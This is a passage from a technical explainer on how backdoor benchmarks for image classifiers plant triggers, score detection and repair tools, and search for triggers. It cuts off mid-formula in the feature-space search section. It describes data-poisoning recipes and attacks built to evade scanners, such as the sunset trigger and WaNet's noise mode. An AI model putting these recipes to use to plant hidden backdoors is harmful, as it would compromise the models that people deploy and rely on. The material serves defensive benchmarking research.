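# How backdoor benchmarks for image classifiers choose triggers, scope and classes

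## Planted backdoors and what a benchmark does with them

A backdoor in an image classifier is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model so that it gives a wrong output of their choice when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Many sources call this a "trojan". For example, a model might classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it has a sticker on it, but still classify stop signs without the sticker correctly. Researchers first studied backdoors as a security threat, but now they also plant them in their own models to test whether a tool for inspecting or repairing models can find them. A backdoor benchmark is a collection of such models, with a task and a way of scoring it.

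### How relabelled images plant a backdoor

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each class, such as cat or truck. Users read each number as the probability that the image belongs to that class, and the class with the highest number is the model's answer. During training, an algorithm works through a large collection of images, each labeled with its true class, and adjusts the function's many parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels. The model learns which images belong to which class only from these labels, so anyone who can tamper with the training data can change what the model learns. This tampering is called data poisoning.

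Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced what became the standard recipe in *BadNets*. One of their triggers for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner is always dark in the original pictures, so no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor by accident. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the bright pixel, gave the copies the label they wanted and trained an ordinary network on the originals and copies together. In one series of runs, they labelled copies of one digit as one other digit, and they tried all 90 ordered pairs. The networks failed to give the planted label to at most 0.09% of the test digits with the bright pixel. The error on unmarked digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the marked copies, and for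 some pairs it was slightly lower.

A backdoored classifier looks normal partly because of how people test it. They use labelled, held-out images that don't contain the trigger, so the test never activates the backdoor. The network can also learn the backdoor with little loss of accuracy on clean images, because it can easily detect the feature that distinguishes marked images from unmarked ones. Gu and colleagues describe the ideal attack as two networks, an ordinary classifier and a trigger detector, joined by a last layer in which the detector's output can override the classifier's. An attacker who has to keep to a given architecture can't add a second network, but training on poisoned data produced a single network that did both jobs. In the digit networks, the first layer contained filters that served only to detect the trigger.

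Simpler classifiers can be backdoored too. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports experiments that include random forests and linear support vector machines, on MNIST and a similar collection of clothing pictures. The trigger worked at least 96.7% of the time in every condition, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Flipping labels without a trigger, by contrast, visibly damaged ordinary performance.

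Attacks like the one above are called "dirty-label" because the marked images carry false labels. In a "clean-label" attack, the marked images keep their true labels. Another attack, FLIP, changes only labels and leaves every image unaltered. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker first trains models on conventionally poisoned data, then searches for false labels on the clean images that would push a new model along the same training path. Changing 3% of the labels was enough to make the victim model classify 99.7% of truck images with the trigger as "deer", although it had never seen the trigger during training.

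### Notation

Let the clean training set consist of $n$ images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and let $f_\theta(x)$ be the output of a model with parameters $\theta$. Four more symbols describe the backdoor:

- $T$ is the trigger function, which takes an image and returns the same image with the trigger in it.
- $S$ is the source set, the images on which the builder wants the trigger to work. For a universal backdoor it holds every image outside the target class, and for a class-specific one it holds the images of a single source class.
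- $t$ is the target class, the wrong answer that the backdoor produces.
- $\rho = m/n$ is the poisoning rate, where $m$ is the number of poisoned images.

With a loss $\ell$ for each image, training on the poisoned set then means choosing $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_j)),\, t\big), \qquad x_j \in S.$$

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) write the objective as the same two sums in *SoK*, their systematic study of trigger size, position and colour. The first sum trains the model to predict the true labels, and the second trains it to predict $t$ whenever the trigger is present. With a small $\rho$, the first sum has far more terms, which helps to keep ordinary behaviour intact. A larger $\rho$ strengthens the backdoor but somewhat lowers ordinary accuracy, and Gu and colleagues saw both effects on MNIST.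 The formula assumes that the poisoned images are added to the clean ones. If they replace their originals, the first sum loses $m$ terms.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from the source set that it assigns to the target class. Writing $\hat y(x)$ for the model's answer,

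$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[\hat y(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[\hat y(T(x)) = t \mid x \in S].$$

An invented model is tested on 10,000 photographs, 1,000 in each of ten classes. It classifies 9,200 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. The model has a universal backdoor with the target "deer". The evaluator puts the trigger on the 9,000 photographs that do not show deer, and the model classifies 8,550 of them as deer, an attack success rate of 95%. If the backdoor were specific to trucks, only the 1,000 truck photographs would count, and 950 classified as deer would give the same 95%.

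The count excludes the deer photographs because a model could label them deer simply by classifying them correctly. If they were included, a model with no backdoor that ignored the trigger and recognised 92% of deer would label at least 920 of the 10,000 triggered images as deer, and so score at least 9.2%. The formula in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) makes this exclusion explicit.

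An attack's measured success rate can be above zero even when the model has no backdoor. Dey and Islam trained models on clean labels and measured how often they put triggered images in the target class through ordinary confusion. The rate was 0.1% for trucks and deer and 6.1% for dogs and cats. A success rate of 7% after a repair therefore means the backdoor still works for trucks and deer, but is close to ordinary confusion for dogs and cats.

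Attack success rate and clean accuracy need to be reported together. A "repaired" model that labels every image "frog" has an attack success rate of zero for any other target. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported attack success rate, while only about 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. The omission matters in practice, because when the same team ran defences on ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, several left the model with a clean accuracy of about zero.

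### From attack to test instrument

Gu and colleagues were concerned with outsourced training, where a customer pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on a private set of images. A backdoored network can easily pass this test. To show that the danger went beyond digits, they poisoned a system that locates and classifies American road signs, using Post-it-sized pictures of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as triggers. Each trigger made the network misclassify more than 90% of stop signs as speed limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

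*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, an insider who can slip a few pictures into the training set of a face recognition system but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. One trigger was a cartoon of Hello Kitty blended faintly over the whole photograph. Many later benchmarks include this "blended attack". Another trigger was a pair of glasses pasted onto the face. With one pattern of purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned pictures in a training set of around 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. Chen, Liu and colleagues also measured how often a wrong trigger activated the backdoor, since they thought a good attack should keep this at 0%.

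Fifty-seven poisoned pictures in 600,000 is about one in ten thousand. The data covered 1,283 people, with an average of some 470 pictures each, and the training procedure drew the same number of pictures for every person in each pass. If the target had an average number of pictures, roughly a tenth of what the network saw under that name would have been poisoned. The poisoning rate within the target class can therefore be much higher than the rate over the whole training set, and the possible gap grows with the number of classes.

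Researchers began planting backdoors to test tools because the evaluator then knows the trigger and the target in advance. If a tool reports nothing about an ordinary classifier, nobody can tell whether it missed a fault or there was none to find. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* and built an ImageNet benchmark on it. They were testing interpretability tools, which are meant to help people understand what a network has learned. TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence research agency IARPA, applied the idea to more than 19,000 models of many kinds, about half of them backdoored.

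### What benchmarks ask of a tool

The simplest task is detection, which means deciding whether a finished model has a backdoor. A tool usually gives each model a suspicion score, and the usual measure of its performance is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 50%. Detection is difficult because whether a model has a backdoor depends partly on its history, and the tool can examine only the finished model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, TrojAI's final report, that a network which keeps misclassifying one category may be backdoored or just badly trained, and that such false alarms were a problem throughout the programme.

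A benchmark can also supply a model known to be backdoored and require the tool to identify the target class or the trigger itself. Tools often look for the trigger by trigger inversion, an optimisation that searches for an input change which sends many images to one class. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest with separate tracks for detecting backdoors, naming the target class and recovering the trigger. The best detection entry reached an AUROC of 99.98%, and the best entry for naming the target was right 98.6% of the time. In the trigger track, entrants had to mark the position and shape of the trigger patch. They were scored on the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the total area the two covered, and the best entry managed 28.4%. The three scales are not comparable, but it is clear enough that a tool can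 detect a backdoor and identify its target class without being able to mark out the trigger accurately.

A reconstructed trigger can also work on the model without meaning anything to a person. Casper and colleagues therefore tested whether tools could help people recognise the trigger. They showed people the images a tool had produced and asked them to pick the true trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

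Then there is removal. The tool has to return a model in which the trigger no longer works and everything else still does. TrojAI scored this with a measure called Fidelity, which Reese and colleagues define as

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}},$$

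where ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair takes the invented model above from a success rate of 95% to 19%, and from a clean accuracy of 92% to 87.4%, its Fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Wiping out the backdoor completely while halving the accuracy would earn 0.5. Ordinary confusion between classes matters here too. A dog-to-cat backdoor that starts at 99% and falls to the 6.1% of a clean model can score no more than about 0.94 if accuracy stays the same, though nothing of the backdoor is left.

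All these tasks start from a finished model, as do nearly 60% of the defences in the survey by Abad and colleagues. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a suite of 20 attacks and 32 defences, also includes defences that act earlier or later. Some pick poisoned images out of the training set, some train a clean model on poisoned data, and some catch triggered images while the model is in use.

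### What the builder has to choose

Whatever the task, someone must first decide what to plant:

- The family of the trigger settles whether it is a patch, a change to the whole image or an object that was in the photograph all along.
- The scope settles whether the trigger should work on images of any class or only on those of one class.
- The source is the true class of the images that the backdoor should misclassify, and a universal backdoor leaves it open.
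- The target is the wrong class that the model should give, which may look much like the source or nothing like it.
- The strength is how reliably the trigger works, and it depends on the poisoning rate and, even more in the 2023 experiments of Abad and colleagues, on the size of the trigger.

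## Patch triggers

A patch trigger is a small picture, such as a coloured square or a smiley face, that covers part of the image. The bright pixel and the yellow Post-it of the *BadNets* experiments were both patches. Two grids of numbers, each the height and width of the image, are enough to describe one. The mask $m$ holds a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for each pixel. The trigger function is then

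$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the photograph. Where it is 0, the photograph stays as it was, and values in between mix the two. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, wrote triggers this way because the same formula lets a computer search for them.

Apart from the poisoning rate, the builder sets everything through the mask $m$ and the pattern $\Delta$. The non-zero region of the mask determines the patch's size, shape and position, and the pattern determines its colour and texture. If the mask falls gradually from 1 to 0 at the border, the patch has soft edges.

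### Three recipes and the shortcuts they block

Training rewards the network for telling patched images from unpatched ones, which it can often do in more than one way. If a builder pastes a clownfish into the same corner of every poisoned image, the network might learn to recognise the clownfish or to react to any sharp-edged square in that corner. The attack success rate would be the same either way, because the test images carry the same patch in the same place. But a tool that correctly reported "a sharp-edged square" would get no credit, since the official answer is "clownfish".

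The patches in Casper and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark show a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. They measure 64×64 pixels in a 224×224 image, or about 8% of the area. Before pasting a patch, the researchers randomly altered its colours and added noise to every pixel. They then placed it at a random position and blurred its edges. They explain only the blur, which was meant to keep the network from simply associating sharp edges with the trigger. The other steps presumably keep it from relying on exact pixel values or position.

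Poisoning one image in 3,000, or a little over 400 of the 1.28 million in ImageNet's training set, was enough for success rates between 92% and 98%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, though the network was also trained on eight backdoors of other kinds.

TrojAI's first round used much plainer patches. Testers at NIST, the American standards institute, drew imaginary traffic signs and superimposed them on road scenes, according to *image-classification-jun2020*. The trigger was a polygon with 3 to 12 sides, in a single random colour, placed on the sign. It covered roughly 6% or 20% of the sign, and the testers poisoned roughly 10% or 50% of the images in the target class. They also varied the weather, the viewing angle, the scale and the sign's location, and rotated images by up to 30 degrees. The polygon's position therefore varied from image to image, and a network that relied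 only on certain pixels would have missed it. For the second round, NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* gives wider ranges, with polygons covering 2% to 25% of the image area and between 1% and 50% of the target class poisoned.

Planting a trigger can also fail. Because of a bug in the first round's code, four of the 1,000 models that NIST released for training detectors and two of the test models were labelled "poisoned" but had no trigger.

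Sometimes the builder makes a trigger depend on its position or colour. Reese and colleagues describe TrojAI polygons that worked only on the bottom left of the object, or only in red. To teach a network these distinctions, the builder has to show it counterexamples, such as a blue polygon on a correctly labelled image. TrojAI often used such non-working triggers, mainly to tie a trigger to one source class.

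For the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, Mazeika and colleagues gave each network its own rectangle of random pixels. Unlike Casper and colleagues, they put the patch in the same place in every poisoned image, and its size was also fixed. The pixels were black and white in most of the contest and coloured in the track where entrants had to locate the patch. Random pixels are unlikely to appear in a photograph by chance, but a network trained on one random pattern might well respond to others. The organisers therefore added a "specificity loss", an extra training term that made the network behave normally when given a wrong trigger. Without it, several patches might have worked, giving the locating task more than one right answer.

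Fixing the trigger's position also makes it possible to score entrants by mask overlap. Overlap would mean little for a smiley that works anywhere in the image, and Casper and colleagues instead test whether people can recognise the trigger.

### How much each setting matters

Papers on patch attacks have used poisoning rates anywhere from 0.5% to 50%, along with many sizes and positions, so their success rates are hard to compare. In 2023 Abad and colleagues varied the settings together. They used:

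- square patches with sides of 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width
- five positions, namely the four corners and the middle
- three colours: black, white and a randomly chosen green
- poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%
- three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 120,000 photographs in 200 classes
- four network architectures: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

They ran every combination five times and also tried two whole-image attacks. They report 11,120 backdoored models, but this seems to include green patches on MNIST, which they say they left out because MNIST images are greyscale. Without those, the total is 9,920.

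The largest patch in this sweep has sides 8% of the image width, so it covers only 0.64% of the area. It is far smaller than the patch in the ImageNet benchmark, whose sides are 29% of the width.

Patch size had the largest effect on attack success. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, with a black patch in the bottom right corner and 1% of the images poisoned, ResNet's attack success rate rose from 40% to more than 90% when the patch grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width. In another comparison, GoogLeNet's rate rose from around 10% to more than 80%. With ten classes, a model can score about 10% without any backdoor if the test includes the target class's own images, so GoogLeNet had practically no backdoor with the smaller patch. A higher poisoning rate often raised the success rate a lot for small patches but made almost no difference for large ones.

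The best position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, patches below 8% worked better in the corners than in the middle, and at 8% the position hardly mattered. On TinyImageNet, patches in the middle worked, but those in the corners mostly had success rates around 0%. The best corner result was about 40%, with a large green patch. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because the objects in TinyImageNet, unlike those in the other two datasets, are often off-centre. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and TinyImageNet also differs in its number of classes and image size.

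The results for colour are just as uneven, and no colour or position was best everywhere. Black patches in the corners of MNIST images did badly because the corners are already black. On CIFAR-10, with a 4% patch and 0.5% of the images poisoned, the attack's success rate on GoogLeNet went from about 10% with a black patch to almost 90% with a white one, and the reason is less clear.

These results all come from transfer learning. Abad and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and froze most of their layers, so the networks had to detect the patch largely with features they had already learned. AlexNet didn't learn the backdoor at all until they unfroze more layers. They conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when training from scratch. Casper and colleagues also started from a pretrained network, but their backdoor worked at a poisoning rate one-fifteenth of the lowest in the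 sweep, perhaps because their patch was much larger.

A setting that determines whether a model learns a backdoor does not necessarily affect how easy the backdoor is to detect. In TrojAI's first round, NIST plotted the detectors' errors against the size of the polygon triggers and against the share of poisoned images, and found no clear pattern for either. Even the smallest polygons covered about 2% of the sign, though, so these results provide little evidence about very weak triggers.

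### Searching for the patch

Trigger inversion runs the planting process backwards. The person inspecting the model has some clean images but knows neither the trigger nor the target. Wang and colleagues pick a class $t$, treat it as if it were the target, and look for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_{x} \ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, t\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

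The first term is small when the patch makes the model classify the images as class $t$. The second penalizes the patch's size: $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of all the mask values, roughly the number of pixels that the patch covers. The program adjusts the weight $\lambda$, which balances the two terms, during the search so that the patch keeps working on more than 99% of the images. The model's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed. The mask can take fractional values, so the program can improve it in small steps, just as training improves a network.

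A patch that makes a model classify any image as a frog suggests a backdoor only if the patch is unusually small. Practically every class of every model has such a patch, since it can cover most of the photograph with something that looks like a member of that class. If the builder trained the model to call anything with a certain 16-pixel square a frog, those 16 pixels are enough, while the other classes should need many more.

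The program repeats the search for every class and checks whether any of the resulting patches is unusually small. It calculates the median patch size and how far each patch's size is from that median. It then takes the median of these distances and multiplies it by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. Each class's anomaly index is its patch's distance from the median size divided by this scaled value. The program flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

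In an invented example, the search returns patches of 20, 80, 85, 90, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels for a model's nine classes. The median is 100 and the median distance from it is 15, which becomes 22.2 after the multiplication. The 20-pixel patch has an index of 80/22.2, or 3.6, so the program flags its class. If the builder had planted a bigger trigger and the smallest patch had been 60 pixels, the index would be 1.8. The program would then pass the model as clean, even if the search had recovered the trigger perfectly.

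This method works best on a small patch in a fixed place. The formula can represent such a trigger exactly, since one mask and one pattern work for every image. The size penalty favours it in the search, and it stands out clearly from the patches for the other classes. The method also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class, which is not true of a class-specific backdoor.

The original tests used something close to this ideal case. Wang and colleagues backdoored four classifiers with a white square that covered about 1% of the image, always in the bottom right corner. They also tested two face recognition models from an earlier attack, which used triggers designed to excite particular neurons. All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. But in one of the four classifiers with white squares, which recognised faces from YouTube videos,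 the program wrongly flagged 23 other classes along with the real target.

The reconstructed patches worked on the models at least as well as the originals, but they were smaller, sometimes by a lot:

| Model | Planted patch (pixels) | Recovered mask (sum of values) | Recovered / planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
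| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.1 | 30% |
| Neuron-targeted, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% |
| Neuron-targeted, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% |

In the first four models, the recovered patch was in the right place and looked roughly like the original, but in the last two it was elsewhere in the image and looked different. Recovered patches are smaller than the originals partly because the size penalty removes any pixel the model doesn't need. The network may also never have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour. A smaller patch that works is fine for someone who only wants to know whether the model has a backdoor, but a benchmark that scores overlap with the true mask counts it as a partial failure.

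Wang and colleagues also tested how large a patch could be before the planted class stopped standing out. On the traffic signs, which are 32×32 pixels, the limit was 14×14, or about 19% of the image. It was 18% on MNIST and 39% on the YouTube faces, which have 1,283 classes. They explain that with more classes, the patches for classes without a backdoor have to be larger, so a larger planted patch still looks small by comparison. Planting many backdoors also defeats the test, since small patches are then no longer unusual. On the traffic signs this happened once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets, although the search still recovered the triggers.

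### Adding assumptions about what a trigger looks like

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, examined the patches that this kind of search returns when it goes wrong. Some were scattered over the image or far too large. Others looked like a planted patch but covered up the traffic sign, so it was no surprise that the model got the sign wrong. There were also patches that included the real trigger along with a lot of extra pixels. They kept the basic objective and added four penalties:

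- A size penalty applies to the mask and to any colour that the pattern has outside it.
- A smoothness penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so scattered dots cost more than a compact blob.
- A blocking penalty is high if the model can no longer recognise the image once the patch area has been blanked out.
- An isolation penalty is high if the patch on its own, without any photograph around it, doesn't produce the target class.

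They also replaced the simple size measure in the outlier test with a score that combines the patch's size, smoothness and performance on such checks.

These penalties encode assumptions about what a trigger should look like. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of the image, arguing that a patch in the middle would probably hide something important. That restriction suits traffic signs, but on TinyImageNet, Abad and colleagues could get patches to work reliably only in the middle.

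Guo and colleagues measured how well the recovered mask matched the true one with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. For an 8×8 white square in the bottom right corner of the traffic signs, Neural Cleanse scored 0.58 and TABOR 0.97. For a 60×60 black square in the same corner of ImageNet photographs, they scored 0.05 and 0.84. Across ten black squares on ImageNet, TABOR scored between 0.44 and 0.96, but across ten Firefox logos of the same sizes it never scored above 0.42. The logos and squares were in different corners, so the pattern may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits with a later decision at TrojAI, where Reese and colleagues gave the polygons in their object-detection rounds a texture to make inversion harder.

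It is hard to say how well Neural Cleanse works, even on simple patches. The Neural Cleanse paper reported detecting white squares in a traffic sign dataset without trouble, but Guo and colleagues found that on the same dataset it often missed the backdoor and once reported one in a clean model. Guo and colleagues were promoting a competing tool, but other tests also gave mixed results. Abad and colleagues tried it on four CIFAR-10 networks with a green patch in the middle of the image. It identified the target in two, flagged the third but named the wrong target, and missed the backdoor in the fourth. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, where the organisers had deliberately made the backdoors hard to detect, Mazeika and colleagues report that it named the right target 55.7% of the time and scored 6.6% for mask overlap, compared with the winner's 28.4%.

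Trigger inversion has held up better than this first version of it. Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models got larger. But it needs to be adapted to the trigger. Casper and colleagues first reproduced TABOR's results on small triggers, then had to retune it for their 64×64 patches. For triggers that restyle the whole photograph, they also had to relax its penalties and let the mask cover the entire image. Wang, Mei and colleagues report in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searches that assume a fixed pattern of pixels fail on such triggers.

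## Triggers that change the whole image

A builder can also spread the trigger over the entire image by changing the image's texture, colours or geometry. These triggers differ in whether a person can see the change and in how much of it stays the same across images. Blending mixes the same pixels into every photograph. A colour filter applies the same rule to every photograph, but it changes a blue sky differently from a red car. Some attacks compute a new trigger for each image.

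| Trigger | Can a person see it? | What stays the same on every image |
|---|---|---|
| Style transfer | Yes | The picture that supplies the style |
| Colour filter | Yes | The rule for changing colours |
| Blended pattern | Often faintly | The pattern and its strength |
| Slight warp | Hardly | How far each point moves, and in which direction |
| Marks drawn for each image | Yes | Only the network that draws them |
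| Noise computed for each image | Hardly | The hidden text and the network that hides it |

### Styles and colour filters

Style transfer redraws a photograph in the texture and colours of another picture. Casper and colleagues used it for four of their ImageNet triggers, with jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans and wood grain as the styles. The standard method relies on a network that can already classify images. Let $F_l(z)$ be the output of the network's layer $l$ for an image $z$, arranged with one row for each feature and one column for each position. Given a photograph $x$ and a style picture $s$, the program searches for the image $z$ that minimises

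$$\lVert F_c(z)-F_c(x)\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_l \lVert G_l(z)-G_l(s)\rVert^2, \qquad G_l(z)=F_l(z)\,F_l(z)^{\top}.$$

The content loss, on the left, is small when a chosen layer $c$ detects the same features in the same places as in the photograph, so a ladle still looks like a ladle. The style loss, on the right, compares the matrices $G_l$. Each entry of $G_l$ is the product of two features, summed over all positions, so it depends on which features occur together but not on where they occur. Photographs in the jaguar style therefore all have spots, but in different places. The weight $\beta$ balances the two losses.

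Casper and colleagues restyled one image in 3,000, the same rate as for their patches. The jaguar, elephant-skin and jellybean triggers then worked on 96% to 100% of the test images, and wood grain on 82%.

Colour filters are much simpler. For TrojAI's second round, NIST used five Instagram filters (Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster) as an alternative to polygons. It compares their effect to adding a sepia tone. Unlike the polygons, which sat on the traffic sign, the filters also changed the background. A filter has no position or size to choose, but it can change some pixels more than others. For example, a filter that halves every pixel's blue value would take 100 off a patch of sky with a value of 200, but only 10 off a dark road with a value of 20.

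### Blended patterns and warps

A blended trigger mixes a fixed picture $\Delta$ into every photograph with a weight $\alpha$:

$$T(x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\Delta.$$

This is the patch formula with a mask that equals $\alpha$ everywhere. Besides the Hello Kitty cartoon, Chen and colleagues tried a picture of random pixels, which was harder to notice at the same strength. With 115 poisoned pictures, it had a success rate above 97%. The name "blended attack" refers to the mixing, and the trigger doesn't always cover the whole image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) compares its own method with a "blended attack" whose trigger is a small square in one corner at 10% opacity.

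Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. They build the warp like this:

1. Lay an even grid of 4×4 points over the image and give each point a random displacement.
2. Rescale the displacements to a chosen average strength.
3. Interpolate smoothly between the points, so that every pixel has a displacement, and cut off any that would reach outside the image.
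4. Fill each pixel of the new image with the colour found at the displaced position in the old one.

The builder makes the warp once and applies it to every triggered image. With 10% of the images poisoned, the success rate was about 99% or higher on all four datasets. Forty people trained to look for the warp and other triggers mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones.

At first, the networks relied on small traces that warping leaves in individual pixels instead of learning the warp itself. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoors by finding a few scattered dots that had the same effect. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode". They applied a disturbed version of the warp to another 20% of the training images and kept the true labels, so the network had to distinguish the real warp from altered ones. After this change, Neural Cleanse no longer flagged the models. The blurred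 edges of the ImageNet patches have much the same purpose.

### A separate trigger for each image

The same two researchers had earlier tried to do without a common trigger altogether. In the attack that Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, describe, a generator looks at an image and draws a mask and a pattern for it. Left alone, the generator would settle on one pattern for everything. They prevent this with a "diversity loss",

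$$\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert}{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert},$$

which is large when the generator $g$ draws similar patterns for two different images. They also put the trigger of one image on another in 10% of the training cases and kept the true label. On CIFAR-10 an image's own trigger then worked 99.3% of the time, while with a borrowed trigger the model still gave the right class for 88.2% of the images. When they left out the borrowed triggers, that figure fell to around 10%, and Neural Cleanse flagged the model with an anomaly index of 9.43, far above its threshold of 2.

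The marks are visible, and Nguyen and Tran themselves call them unnatural. The marks do not have to cover the whole image, but they pose the same problem for a search as triggers that do, because no single patch reproduces them.

Li and colleagues made the per-image trigger hard to see with a technique for hiding messages in pictures. An encoder network takes an image and a short text, such as the name of the target class, and returns an image that looks nearly the same. A decoder network is trained alongside it to recover the text. The two images differ by faint noise that covers the whole picture and depends on its content. Benchmarks usually list this attack as SSBA, for "sample-specific backdoor attack". With 10% of the images poisoned, it worked on 99.5% of test images from 200 ImageNet classes.

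Li and colleagues call triggers "sample-specific" if no two images have the same one. Their definition doesn't require a trigger to fail on other images, a requirement the Input-Aware attack enforces with borrowed triggers. They tested whether their own triggers fail on other images by adding to each test image the noise computed for a different one. The attack's success rate dropped to 23.3% on ImageNet but was still 98.1% on a dataset of faces, so in practice a trigger made for one face worked on almost any other. They suggest that faces are similar enough for the noise to carry over.

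### Why a small mask misses these triggers

Neural Cleanse and its successors look for one mask and one pattern that work on many images. Mixing a fixed pattern into a photograph can fade or tint it, but it can't do much else:

- It can't raise the contrast, because that means multiplying the original values by more than 1.
- It can't produce a sepia tone, because the new red value would have to depend on the old green and blue ones.
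- It can't warp the image, because the new colour would have to come from a neighbouring position.
- It can't draw a different pattern for each image.

A blended picture fits the formula, but the size penalty works against it. In a 224×224 image, a pattern at 10% strength has a mask sum of about 5,018, more than the 4,096 of a solid 64×64 patch. The search will therefore select almost any smaller patch that also sends images to the target class. If it can't find one, the target class ends up with a patch about as large as those of the other classes, and the outlier test doesn't flag it. The method still works when the network has learned a simpler cue than the builder intended, as in the first version of WaNet.

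When Casper and colleagues adapted TABOR to their style triggers, they gave every pixel the same mask value so that the search could no longer produce a small patch. But the search could still only mix one fixed picture into every photograph, while style transfer places spots or grain according to each photograph's content. No method they tested helped people to recognise the styles.

### Deep Feature Space Trojan

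*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoor designed to evade such scanners. Its trigger makes a photograph look as if it was taken at sunset. To produce this effect, the researchers trained a CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of pictures without matched pairs. One network turns ordinary images into sunset images, another turns them back, and both are trained so that the restored image closely matches the original.

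Training on the sunset images alone taught the model that purplish pictures belong to the target class, so a plain purple filter set off the backdoor just as well. ABS, a scanner that looks for unusual neurons, could reconstruct that filter. So Cheng and colleagues removed the easy cues one at a time. They compared neuron activity on clean and triggered images to find the neurons that reacted most strongly to the trigger. Then they trained another generator to make small image changes that activated just these neurons and made the model choose the target class. They added the resulting images to the training set with their correct labels, retrained the model and repeated the process until the generator found nothing more or they reached their computing limit. In their example, the generator found colour filters in the first two rounds and something subtler in the third.

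Before this retraining, the trigger worked on 85% to almost 100% of the test images across nine classifiers, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. Both changed little during the retraining. Cheng and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse, ABS and a third scanner failed to detect the models. They put the detection figures in their code repository rather than in the paper, so it's hard to judge how close the scanners came.

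The original classifiers, which had no backdoor, recognised only 55% to 88% of the sunset images. Restyling alone makes photographs harder to recognise, so even a perfect repair may not make a classifier as accurate on triggered images as on clean ones.

### Searching in feature space

Wang, Mei and colleagues cite the sunset attack as an example of what pixel searches miss. In backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, they found that a small group of neurons near the end of the network took on roughly the same values for nearly all triggered images, whatever else the images showed. This held for patches, filters, warps and Input-Aware triggers. A trigger can therefore vary at the pixel level but look constant deeper in the network. Their method, FeatureRE, is based on this finding.

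They cut the model in two at its last convolutional layer. Part $A$ turns an image into features, and part $B$ turns the features into a class. The program then searches for an image transformation $F$, itself a neural network, and a mask $m$ that covers features instead of pixels. For a suspected target class $t$ it minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\Big(B\big((1-m)\odot A(x) + m\odot \bar a\big),\, t\Big),$$

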